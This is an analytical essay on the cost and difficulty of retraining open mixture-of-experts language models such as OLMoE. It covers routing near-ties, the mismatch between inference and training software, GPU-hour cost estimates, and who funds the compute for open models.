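Software is no longer much of an obstacle. NVIDIA lists OLMoE as a model its own training software supports, so a second implementation exists. The initial weights are a bigger problem, because the earliest OLMoE checkpoint comes from step 5,000. Unless Ai2's code can regenerate the initial weights from the original seed, a retrainer would have to start from new random ones.

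### Near-ties between experts

An MoE would also be harder to copy because small numerical differences can change which experts it uses. A dense model's output changes smoothly with its input, so a rounding error usually causes only another small error. But when a router picks the top $k$ experts and two scores near the cutoff are almost equal, a rounding error can replace one expert with another.

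Suppose a layer has two experts and runs one per token. For one number in the output, expert 1 gives 4 and expert 2 gives −2. Two machines compute the router scores from the same weights and the same text, but add the numbers in different orders.

| | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Score of expert 1 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Score of expert 2 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Expert that runs | 1 | 2 |
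| Output (probability × expert's value) | 0.50025 × 4 ≈ 2.00 | 0.50025 × (−2) ≈ −1.00 |
| Output if both experts ran | 1.0015 | 0.9985 |

A difference of 0.002 in one score moves the output by 3. If the layer ran both experts and weighted them, the same difference would move it by only 0.003. With scores of 2 and 1, the rounding error would not have changed the choice of expert. In OLMoE the jumps are also smaller than in this example, because a near-tie at the cutoff replaces only the eighth-ranked expert with the ninth and keeps the other seven.

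*Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) works out where such jumps occur. Nearly all inputs near a switch are near a tie between just two experts. The share of inputs near a tie among $n+1$ experts shrinks in proportion to $(\epsilon/R)^n$, where $\epsilon$ is the distance that counts as near and $R$ is the size of the region. If $\epsilon/R$ is 0.01, three-way near-ties are on the order of a hundred times rarer than two-way ones.

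They also considered an input that random noise pushes around, and proved a lower limit on the chance that its experts have changed by time $t$:

$$P(\text{switched by } t)\;\ge\;2\Big(1-\Phi\big(r/\sqrt{t}\big)\Big)$$

Here $r$ is the distance to the nearest switching point, measured in units of the noise, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $t=1$, the probability of switching is at least 32% for an input one unit away and at least 0.3% for an input three units away. Real rounding errors are much more regular than this noise, so the formula helps identify which tokens are at risk but doesn't forecast which will switch. It also covers only a single layer, while in a full model a switch in one layer changes the input of every later router.

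Tran Huu and colleagues propose blending in any expert whose score fell just below the cutoff, a remedy that works on existing models. It removes the jump and improved results in their tests. But it changes the model, so a team that added it to OLMoE would no longer be retraining OLMoE.

### Routes that depend on other texts

In a dense transformer, the other texts in a batch affect how a text is processed only through rounding, but when experts have capacity limits, those texts can also change where its tokens are routed. Suppose a layer with two experts handles four tokens at a time, each token goes to one expert, and no expert takes more than three. The last token is a "7" that the router would send to expert 1. Expert 1 has room for it unless all three earlier tokens went there too. In that case, the "7" skips the layer or, as Li and colleagues describe, goes to its next best expert.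 The three earlier tokens may come from an unrelated document on the same GPU.

At about step 1.05 million, Google's team lost three quarters of its chips and continued on the rest by giving each chip four times as many sequences. This left the recipe unchanged and is harmless for a dense model. In an MoE that enforces capacity on each chip, the same adjustment would change which tokens compete for an expert. It would also change the training signal in any model that computes its load-balancing loss separately on each chip, as OLMoE did.

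The largest models add to the problem because they are too big to train on one chip. Wojdyla puts the working memory for Marin's 535-billion-parameter MoE at almost 8 tebibytes, while the GPU he uses for comparison has 185 gibibytes. The model caps each expert's load, so a team that spread the experts over a different number of GPUs could drop different tokens.

Dropless routing removes the competition between tokens, but some dependence on the batch remains. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, explain that software often picks a different calculation routine for a different batch size. Each routine rounds slightly differently, which is enough to change the choice of expert when router scores are nearly tied.

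### Measured mismatch between two programs

Ma and colleagues measured how often this happens. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128 experts per layer, answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, a text-generation program. They then ran the same problems and answers through the same model weights in Megatron, a training program, and compared which experts each program used.

The two programs made different routing decisions about 10% of the time, counting one decision per token per layer. Because every token passes through many layers, 94% of tokens got a different expert in at least one layer, and the average token did so in about six. The KL divergence between the programs was 0.0015 for this model and 0.0006 for a dense Qwen model. Tokens whose probability more than doubled or halved were about ten times as common in the MoE as in the dense model.

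To find out how much of the gap came from routing, they recorded the experts chosen in SGLang and made Megatron use the same ones. The KL divergence fell by half, to 0.00075, close to the dense model's. This is good evidence that routing caused most of the extra mismatch, because only the choice of experts changed.

The Google team's conversion of the dense Olmo 3 also gave 0.0015, which the team calls the noise floor for one model in two programs. Qwen's MoE gave the same number, but the two tests used different models and text, so 0.0015 isn't a standard threshold. A team porting an MoE would do better to measure a dense model in the same two programs first.

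The mismatch matters most in reinforcement learning, where AMD also replayed recorded routes for Instella-MoE. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) explains that the mismatch makes the approximation behind the training objective more likely to fail. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, a common training method without replay collapsed after 120 steps. By contrast, *Relax* (2026) reports that replay cut the mismatch for the same Qwen model by about 38% in two training systems, but the model's rewards followed the same path with and without it. Replay also has a drawback, since *Router Drift Control* (2026) shows that it changes the training gradient from the one the current model's own routes would produce.

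The mismatch is only a minor problem for someone who reanalyses a released model without retraining it. If a differing decision usually swaps one expert out of eight, about 1.25% of all expert choices change. That would hardly affect a finding such as OLMoE sending nearly every arXiv token to one expert. Claims about which experts process a particular token are less reliable, and a study that makes them should name the software and number format it used.

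### Runs with different seeds

The random seed, which sets the starting weights, matters more than rounding differences when comparing two trained models. Quality hardly varies with the seed, at least in small models such as those of Li and colleagues. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* reports 12 runs, three seeds for each of four designs. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, varied by 0.02 to 0.03 around values near 12.5, and the share of experts that received almost no tokens stayed between 0 and 6%.

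Equal quality doesn't imply equal routing, though. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares MoEs whose routers are wired differently and finds that they reach the same quality. It suggests this happens because the experts hold far more parameters than the router and adapt to whatever routes they get. If that is right, an OLMoE copy could match the original on every held-out text and still divide the work among its experts differently. The criteria Google used for Olmo 3 would not detect this difference.

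Experts are numbered arbitrarily, so comparing the experts in two models requires pairing them up first. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) tests pairs of separately trained MoEs by renumbering the experts of one to fit the other and then mixing the two sets of weights. Without the renumbering, the mixture might average a code expert with a prose expert. If the mixture predicts about as well as the originals, the two runs have found essentially the same solution. The study reports this result for many MoE designs and several kinds of data.

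*PRISM* (2026) compares specialisation across seeds in a vision MoE that learns from several existing "teacher" models. After the researchers paired the experts between runs, the same pattern appeared with every seed. Each teacher used its own group of experts in the early and middle layers, and the groups overlapped in the deepest layer. Pairing favours this result because it picks the arrangement in which two runs look most alike, so even unrelated runs would agree to some degree. Shuffling each expert's preferences before pairing would show how much agreement to expect by chance. A team that retrained OLMoE would need the same control before reporting that its arXiv expert had returned.

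## What retraining costs and who can pay for it

Google could retrain Olmo 3 7B because it makes its own AI chips and owns many of them. Anyone else has to work out how many GPU-hours a run takes and then find someone to pay for them.

### OLMoE in GPU-hours and dollars

The GPU-hours follow from the number of training tokens and the speed of each GPU:

$$\text{GPU-hours}=\frac{\text{training tokens}}{3600\times\text{tokens per second per GPU}}$$

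Muennighoff and colleagues measured 23,600 tokens per second on each H100 for their MoE. At that rate, one ablation run of 130 billion tokens takes about 1,530 GPU-hours, and the full run of 5.13 trillion tokens takes about 60,400. The paper's appendix reports that the full run used 256 GPUs for approximately ten days, or 61,440 GPU-hours. The two figures for the full run differ by less than 2%, partly by luck, because ten days is a rounded number.

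GPU rental prices change from month to month and depend on the provider and the length of the contract. The dollar figures here assume $2.50 an hour for an H100 and $5 for Nvidia's newer B300 and GB200 GPUs, and a reader with a real quote can adjust them in proportion. At these prices, one OLMoE ablation run costs about $3,800 and the full run about $150,000. To turn the finished model into a chat model, the team used 32 GPUs for 33 hours of instruction tuning and 14 hours of preference tuning. That is 1,504 GPU-hours, which costs about the same as one ablation run.

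An ablation needs at least two runs, one with the change and one without, so answering a small question costs closer to $7,700. OLMoE's public logs could replace the run without the change, but only if the outsider's software matches Ai2's closely enough to rule out the code as the cause of a difference in loss.

Some questions cost far more to answer because the result appears only late in training. Repeating OLMoE's test of starting weights with three random seeds for each of the two choices would take six runs of 450 billion tokens each. That would cost about $79,000, more than half the price of training the whole model.

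### From OLMoE to Marin's largest run

The FLOPs in this table are calculated as six operations per active parameter per token. The last column is the time the run would take on one server with eight GPUs of the kind listed, though the two largest models wouldn't fit on it.

| Run | FLOPs | GPU-hours | GPU | Assumed rental cost | On eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, one ablation run | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 1,530 | H100 | $3,800 | 8 days |
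| OLMoE, full run | 4.0 × 10²² | 60,400 | H100 | $150,000 | 10 months |
| Instella-MoE | 1.2 × 10²³ | 180,000 | H100 | $450,000 | 2.6 years |
| Olmo 3 7B (dense) | 2.5 × 10²³ | 165,000 | H100 | $410,000 | 2.3 years |
| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 million | B300 | $8 million | 23 years |
| Marin 535B | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 million | GB200 | $7 million | 20 years |

The GPU-hours for Trinity Large are the number of GPUs times the length of the run, 2,048 GPUs for 33 days. Marin's are calculated the same way, from 768 GPUs for about eleven weeks. AMD trained Instella-MoE on its own chips, so the Instella-MoE row uses OLMoE's speed on H100s and could be off by a factor of two. The Olmo 3 row uses the speed of a similar dense model, 10,000 tokens per second on each H100, as listed in *OLMo-core*, the public page for Ai2's training software.

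The rule, six times active parameters times tokens, closely matches the developers' own counts. For Marin's 129-billion-parameter MoE, it gives 0.96 × 10²³ FLOPs, and Dial gives about 10²³. For Snowball, both give 1.2 × 10²³. The Chinese outlet Huxiu put the 535B run at 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, 8% above the rule, which is too small a difference to affect who can afford a run.

The dollar figures also look consistent with what Arcee spent. At $5 an hour, pretraining Trinity Large would cost $8 million, and Arcee said it spent $20 million in total on four models, including salaries and data. The actual rental price can't have been above about $12 an hour, or this run alone would have used up the entire budget.

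### MoEs get less arithmetic out of each GPU

Olmo 3 7B needed twice as much arithmetic as Instella-MoE, yet the table lists almost the same number of GPU-hours for both, because the Olmo run did about twice as many FLOPs per GPU-hour.

| Model | Type | GPU | Trillion FLOPs per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | MoE | H100 | 180 |
| Ai2's 7B model | Dense | H100 | 420 |
| Trinity Large | MoE | B300 | 230 |
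| Olmicro 2.7B | Dense | B300 | 1,100 |
| Marin 535B | MoE | GB200 | 490 |

On the H100, Ai2's dense code did 2.3 times as much useful arithmetic per hour as OLMoE's. On the B300, a small dense model did more than four times as much as Trinity Large. Model size explains part of the B300 gap, since Trinity Large is spread over many GPUs that must constantly exchange data. Trinity's figure also includes every interruption in 33 days. (The six-operation rule is only approximate for Olmicro, described below, because it has some recurrent layers.)

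OLMoE's twofold saving in training time is evidence that MoEs are cheap, but it was measured against dense code that ran at 37,500 tokens per second. Ai2 has since listed 55,000 tokens per second for a dense model of about the same active size. The MoE would be only about 1.3 times as fast as that model, unless the MoE code improved too.

Ai2 has been working on making mixture-of-experts (MoE) training more efficient. OLMoE's training code split every weight matrix across the GPUs, and each GPU fetched the missing pieces just before it needed them. This works well for a dense model because the GPU uses everything it fetches, but a GPU training OLMoE has to fetch all 64 experts even though each token uses only eight.

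Ai2 released the training system Olmo-core 3 on 1 October 2026. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes its separate path for MoEs, in which the software decides which GPU holds which experts and sends the tokens there. Routing adds data to move, matrix multiplications of irregular size, and work for the CPU that launches each GPU calculation. The team wrote custom low-level routines to reduce this extra work. The paper reports useful arithmetic per GPU at five model sizes, with the parameter counts, batch and number format for each, so a group can estimate what its own training run would cost before renting GPUs. Wiggers (2026) states in *Introducing Olmo-core 3* that the aim is to train MoEs in the trillion-parameter range without losing efficiency.

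An outsider retraining OLMoE could use the new system and would probably need fewer GPU-hours. But a different training program also introduces new differences, as Google found with its data loader.

### Everything before the final run

The price of the final run leaves out the experiments that led to it. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) cites an internal estimate that exploratory work can take up as much as 82% of a training effort. If that share applied to OLMoE, the whole project would have used about 336,000 GPU-hours, or $840,000. Ai2 uses its own estimate to argue for sharing, so it is best read as the high end.

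For Marin's run, Dial planned about 25 days of getting the software running on the new GPUs, 80 days of training and 15 days of buffer. On 768 GPUs, the 25 days of setup alone come to 460,000 GPU-hours, several times OLMoE's full run. Some of that time went on test runs whose results are public. The small models Marin trained to forecast the loss would take another 40,000 H100-hours at OLMoE's speed, which would cost $100,000.

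### What academics have

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions about their hardware and found that one to eight GPUs at a time was a common allocation. The sample is small and two years old, but it gives an idea of the scale of academic hardware. The paper also estimated how long known models would take to train on such machines. Its estimate for Pythia-1B, which the original developers trained in three days on 64 GPUs, was 3 to 18 days.

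Eight H100s running continuously for a year provide about 70,000 GPU-hours. That is enough to train OLMoE with one seed but not two, or to do about 45 ablation runs of 130 billion tokens each. Trinity Large took 23 times as many GPU-hours, on newer chips. Few academics have a server to themselves for a year, so the practical limit is lower. This is why the experiments academics can run on EMO and the routing testbed start from released checkpoints or use very small models.

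*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 large AI systems built since 2019. Companies' share of the total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share belonging to governments and universities shrank. About three quarters of the performance was in the United States and 15% in China. The dataset covers only a minority of the world's AI computing, and company systems are probably the easiest to miss, so companies' actual share may well be higher.

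Britain's public supercomputer Isambard-AI, which opened at the University of Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with a GPU of roughly H100 class. The whole machine could in principle do OLMoE's full training run in half a day. At OLMoE's training speed, it could do the arithmetic for Trinity Large in about two weeks. In practice, hundreds of projects share it. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) started a pilot of a National AI Research Resource in 2024, through which researchers apply for computing time that agencies and companies contribute. The main obstacle to retraining on public machines is therefore getting time on them, since somebody would have to decide that repeating a known result like OLMoE's is worth half a day of a national machine.

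### Who supplies open projects

| Project | Hardware | Who provided it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMoE | 64 to 512 TPU v3 chips | Google's TPU Research Cloud |
| Marin 8B | 512 TPU v5e cores | Google's TPU Research Cloud |
| Marin 535B | 768 GB200 GPUs | The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation |
| Ai2's new cluster | B300 systems | NSF and Nvidia |
| Instella-MoE | AMD's own GPUs | AMD |
| Trinity Large | 2,048 B300 GPUs | Arcee, from venture capital |
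| Olmo 3 7B retraining | TPUs | Google |

The largest public award went to Ai2. In August 2025, NSF and Nvidia gave $152 million to Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science, a project led by Noah A. Smith of Ai2 (Ai2, 2025). Nvidia's share is $77 million and NSF's is about $75 million. Four universities, in Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Mexico and Washington, share the leadership. According to Ai2, the first hardware, run by the company Cirrascale, began operating in May 2026.

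If the entire award went on rented B300s at the assumed $5 an hour, it would buy about 30 million GPU-hours, or some 19 runs the size of Trinity Large. It will buy less than that because it also has to pay for people. It is still a large sum for fully open research, enough in principle to retrain a model like OLMoE many times. It may not be used that way, since a new model attracts more attention than a second copy of an old one.

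Marin has depended on gifts from the start. Google's TPU Research Cloud lent the 512 cores for Marin 8B, which Hall describes as a dramatic jump in the project's resources. The team began training the 32B model on spare chips that Google could take back at any moment, then moved to a stable block of older ones. The grant for the 535B run came from the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori. Open Athena did not announce the grant's dollar value. At the assumed price, the main run alone would cost about $7 million, and Hall expects the grant to support Marin's computing for a year.

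The gift also required the team to move its entire training system from Google's TPUs to Nvidia GPUs hosted by the company CoreWeave before the run. The move succeeded, so open code isn't necessarily tied to one supplier, but the team's choice of supplier depended on the donor.

Nvidia is increasing its funding of public science in general. Constantin (2026) reported in October that the company had committed $1 billion to US science over five years. Spread evenly, that is $200 million a year, more than the whole award to Ai2.

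### Ai2 and pretraining from scratch

OLMoE, EMO, FlexOlmo and the Olmo 3 data all came from Ai2. In June 2026 there was a public dispute over whether Ai2 would keep pretraining models from scratch, and Ai2 staff replied. If Ai2 stopped, outsiders would lose their main source of MoEs with full training records, and no university could easily replace it at the prices above.

Ai2's later releases are better evidence of its plans than the argument was. In May, Iz Beltagy, an original member of the Olmo team who had returned to lead its research, listed larger-scale pretraining among the team's plans. In October Ai2 reported that the next Olmo was already in pretraining, with an architecture that combines experts with two ways of handling earlier text, attention and recurrent layers, which keep a compact running summary. Ai2 described Olmo-core 3 as one of the main systems behind the model. So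 as of December 2026 Ai2 was still pretraining an MoE from scratch, though this doesn't show what it will do after this model.

The second project is aimed at people with little compute. On 30 November 2026, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, all trained with the same recipe. Ai2 released the data, the code and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart. Each model was pretrained, then trained on a further 100 billion curated tokens and 100 billion tokens of long documents.

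Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on one server with eight B300s (192 GPU-hours, or roughly $1,000). The largest takes about a week on 16 such servers (about 21,500 GPU-hours, or $108,000). A university group could therefore repeat the smallest run several times with different seeds, which nobody outside a large laboratory can do with OLMoE. A line fitted to the four smaller models predicted the largest one's average benchmark score to within 0.3 points, so for this family at least, a cheap experiment can be informative about a model ten times the size.

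Olmicro is meant to succeed Pythia, an older suite that had become hard to learn from. Ai2 points out that Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU. Ai2 also released shorter architecture experiments, so researchers can compare design choices under matched conditions or branch off from a checkpoint.

But none of the Olmicro models has experts or a router, so they can't be used to study when routing settles or why the router sends arXiv papers to one expert. An MoE suite built the same way, with several sizes, frequent early checkpoints and more than one seed, would answer several questions that OLMoE left open. The smallest models would probably cost only a few thousand dollars each to train.

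### Was information the scarcer input?

People who build open models tend to argue that limited compute is a smaller obstacle than it is made out to be. Muennighoff and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a lack of open resources and findings about MoE design had kept the field from building cost-efficient open models close to the closed ones. Ai2 argues that closed laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments nobody else sees, so every other laboratory pays to learn the same lessons. If the first laboratory published its findings, others could use them without repeating the experiments.

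If exploratory work is 82% of the cost, as Ai2 reports, copying a recipe cuts the cost more than fivefold by avoiding that work. Better recipes also cut the cost of the final run. Marin's MoE recipe trained 3.6 times as fast in practice as its dense one, and Feuer reports that Snowball beat Marin 32B with a tenth of the FLOPs. Ai2's Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3 7B's MMLU accuracy with 49% fewer training tokens, and Olmicro 2.7B roughly matched the similarly sized SmolLM3 with less than half the tokens.

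Openness accounts for only part of these savings. Each is a comparison between one team's newer work and an older model, and the teams also learned from their own private trial runs and, in Marin's case, had more staff. The savings from copying a recipe and from using an efficient one also can't be multiplied together. They overlap, because a team that adopts a new design has to test it.

Even a generous tenfold saving is smaller than the gaps in the first table. A group with eight GPUs for a year can train OLMoE but would need 23 times as much compute to train Trinity Large. In the two years between OLMoE and Marin's 535B run, the arithmetic needed to train the largest fully open MoE grew about 60-fold. More efficient recipes brought models at OLMoE's level within reach of academic groups, but the compute needed for the largest open models grew faster than those recipes reduced it.

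### Does openness strengthen the owners of compute?

Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) made the opposing case in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in *Nature*. They grant that the most open systems offer real benefits because people can inspect, reuse and extend them. But they argue that openness alone doesn't redistribute power, because AI systems also depend on data, labour, software frameworks and computing power, most of which a few companies control. In their view, openness can even increase that concentration, because companies gain from work that outsiders do on their platforms and because the word "open" helps them in arguments over regulation.

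Of the seven projects in the supplier table, only Arcee's and Ai2's got a substantial part of their computing from someone other than a chip company or its founder, and Nvidia paid for half of Ai2's. A project that needs $7 million of GPU time for one run has to rely on organizations that already have the GPUs.

Chip companies also benefit. In their post, Amirkhanyan and colleagues advertise that the Olmo 3 retraining reached up to 57.4% of the theoretical speed of Google's chips. Ai2's open release gave them this benchmark for free. AMD's Instella-MoE shows that AMD's GPUs can train a competitive MoE. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* lists PyTorch, which began at Meta, and several Nvidia libraries among the new system's foundations, along with custom routines in Nvidia's programming language CUDA. Ai2's fastest MoE code will therefore be easiest to run on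 Nvidia hardware.

It is harder to show that openness makes the concentration worse, because the ownership figures can't show what would have happened without the open releases. Companies' share of AI computing rose while open models spread, but it would surely have risen anyway, since the money came from products. Some evidence also suggests the opposite. Google's retraining showed that a recipe written for Nvidia GPUs works on a rival's chips, and Marin moved in the opposite direction within weeks. Both make it easier to leave a supplier. NSF's $75 million bought a cluster whose results everyone can use, which modestly offsets the concentration.

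The two positions partly address different questions, since one is about the cost of training a given model and the other is about who can train the best one. A published design that halves the cost of training also halves it for a company with 100,000 GPUs, which can combine the design with findings it never publishes. The outsider therefore gains nothing relative to the largest owners. But that doesn't matter to someone who wants to know whether OLMoE's shared-expert result holds up with a different seed. Two runs at about $3,800 each would answer that question, using data and settings that are already public.
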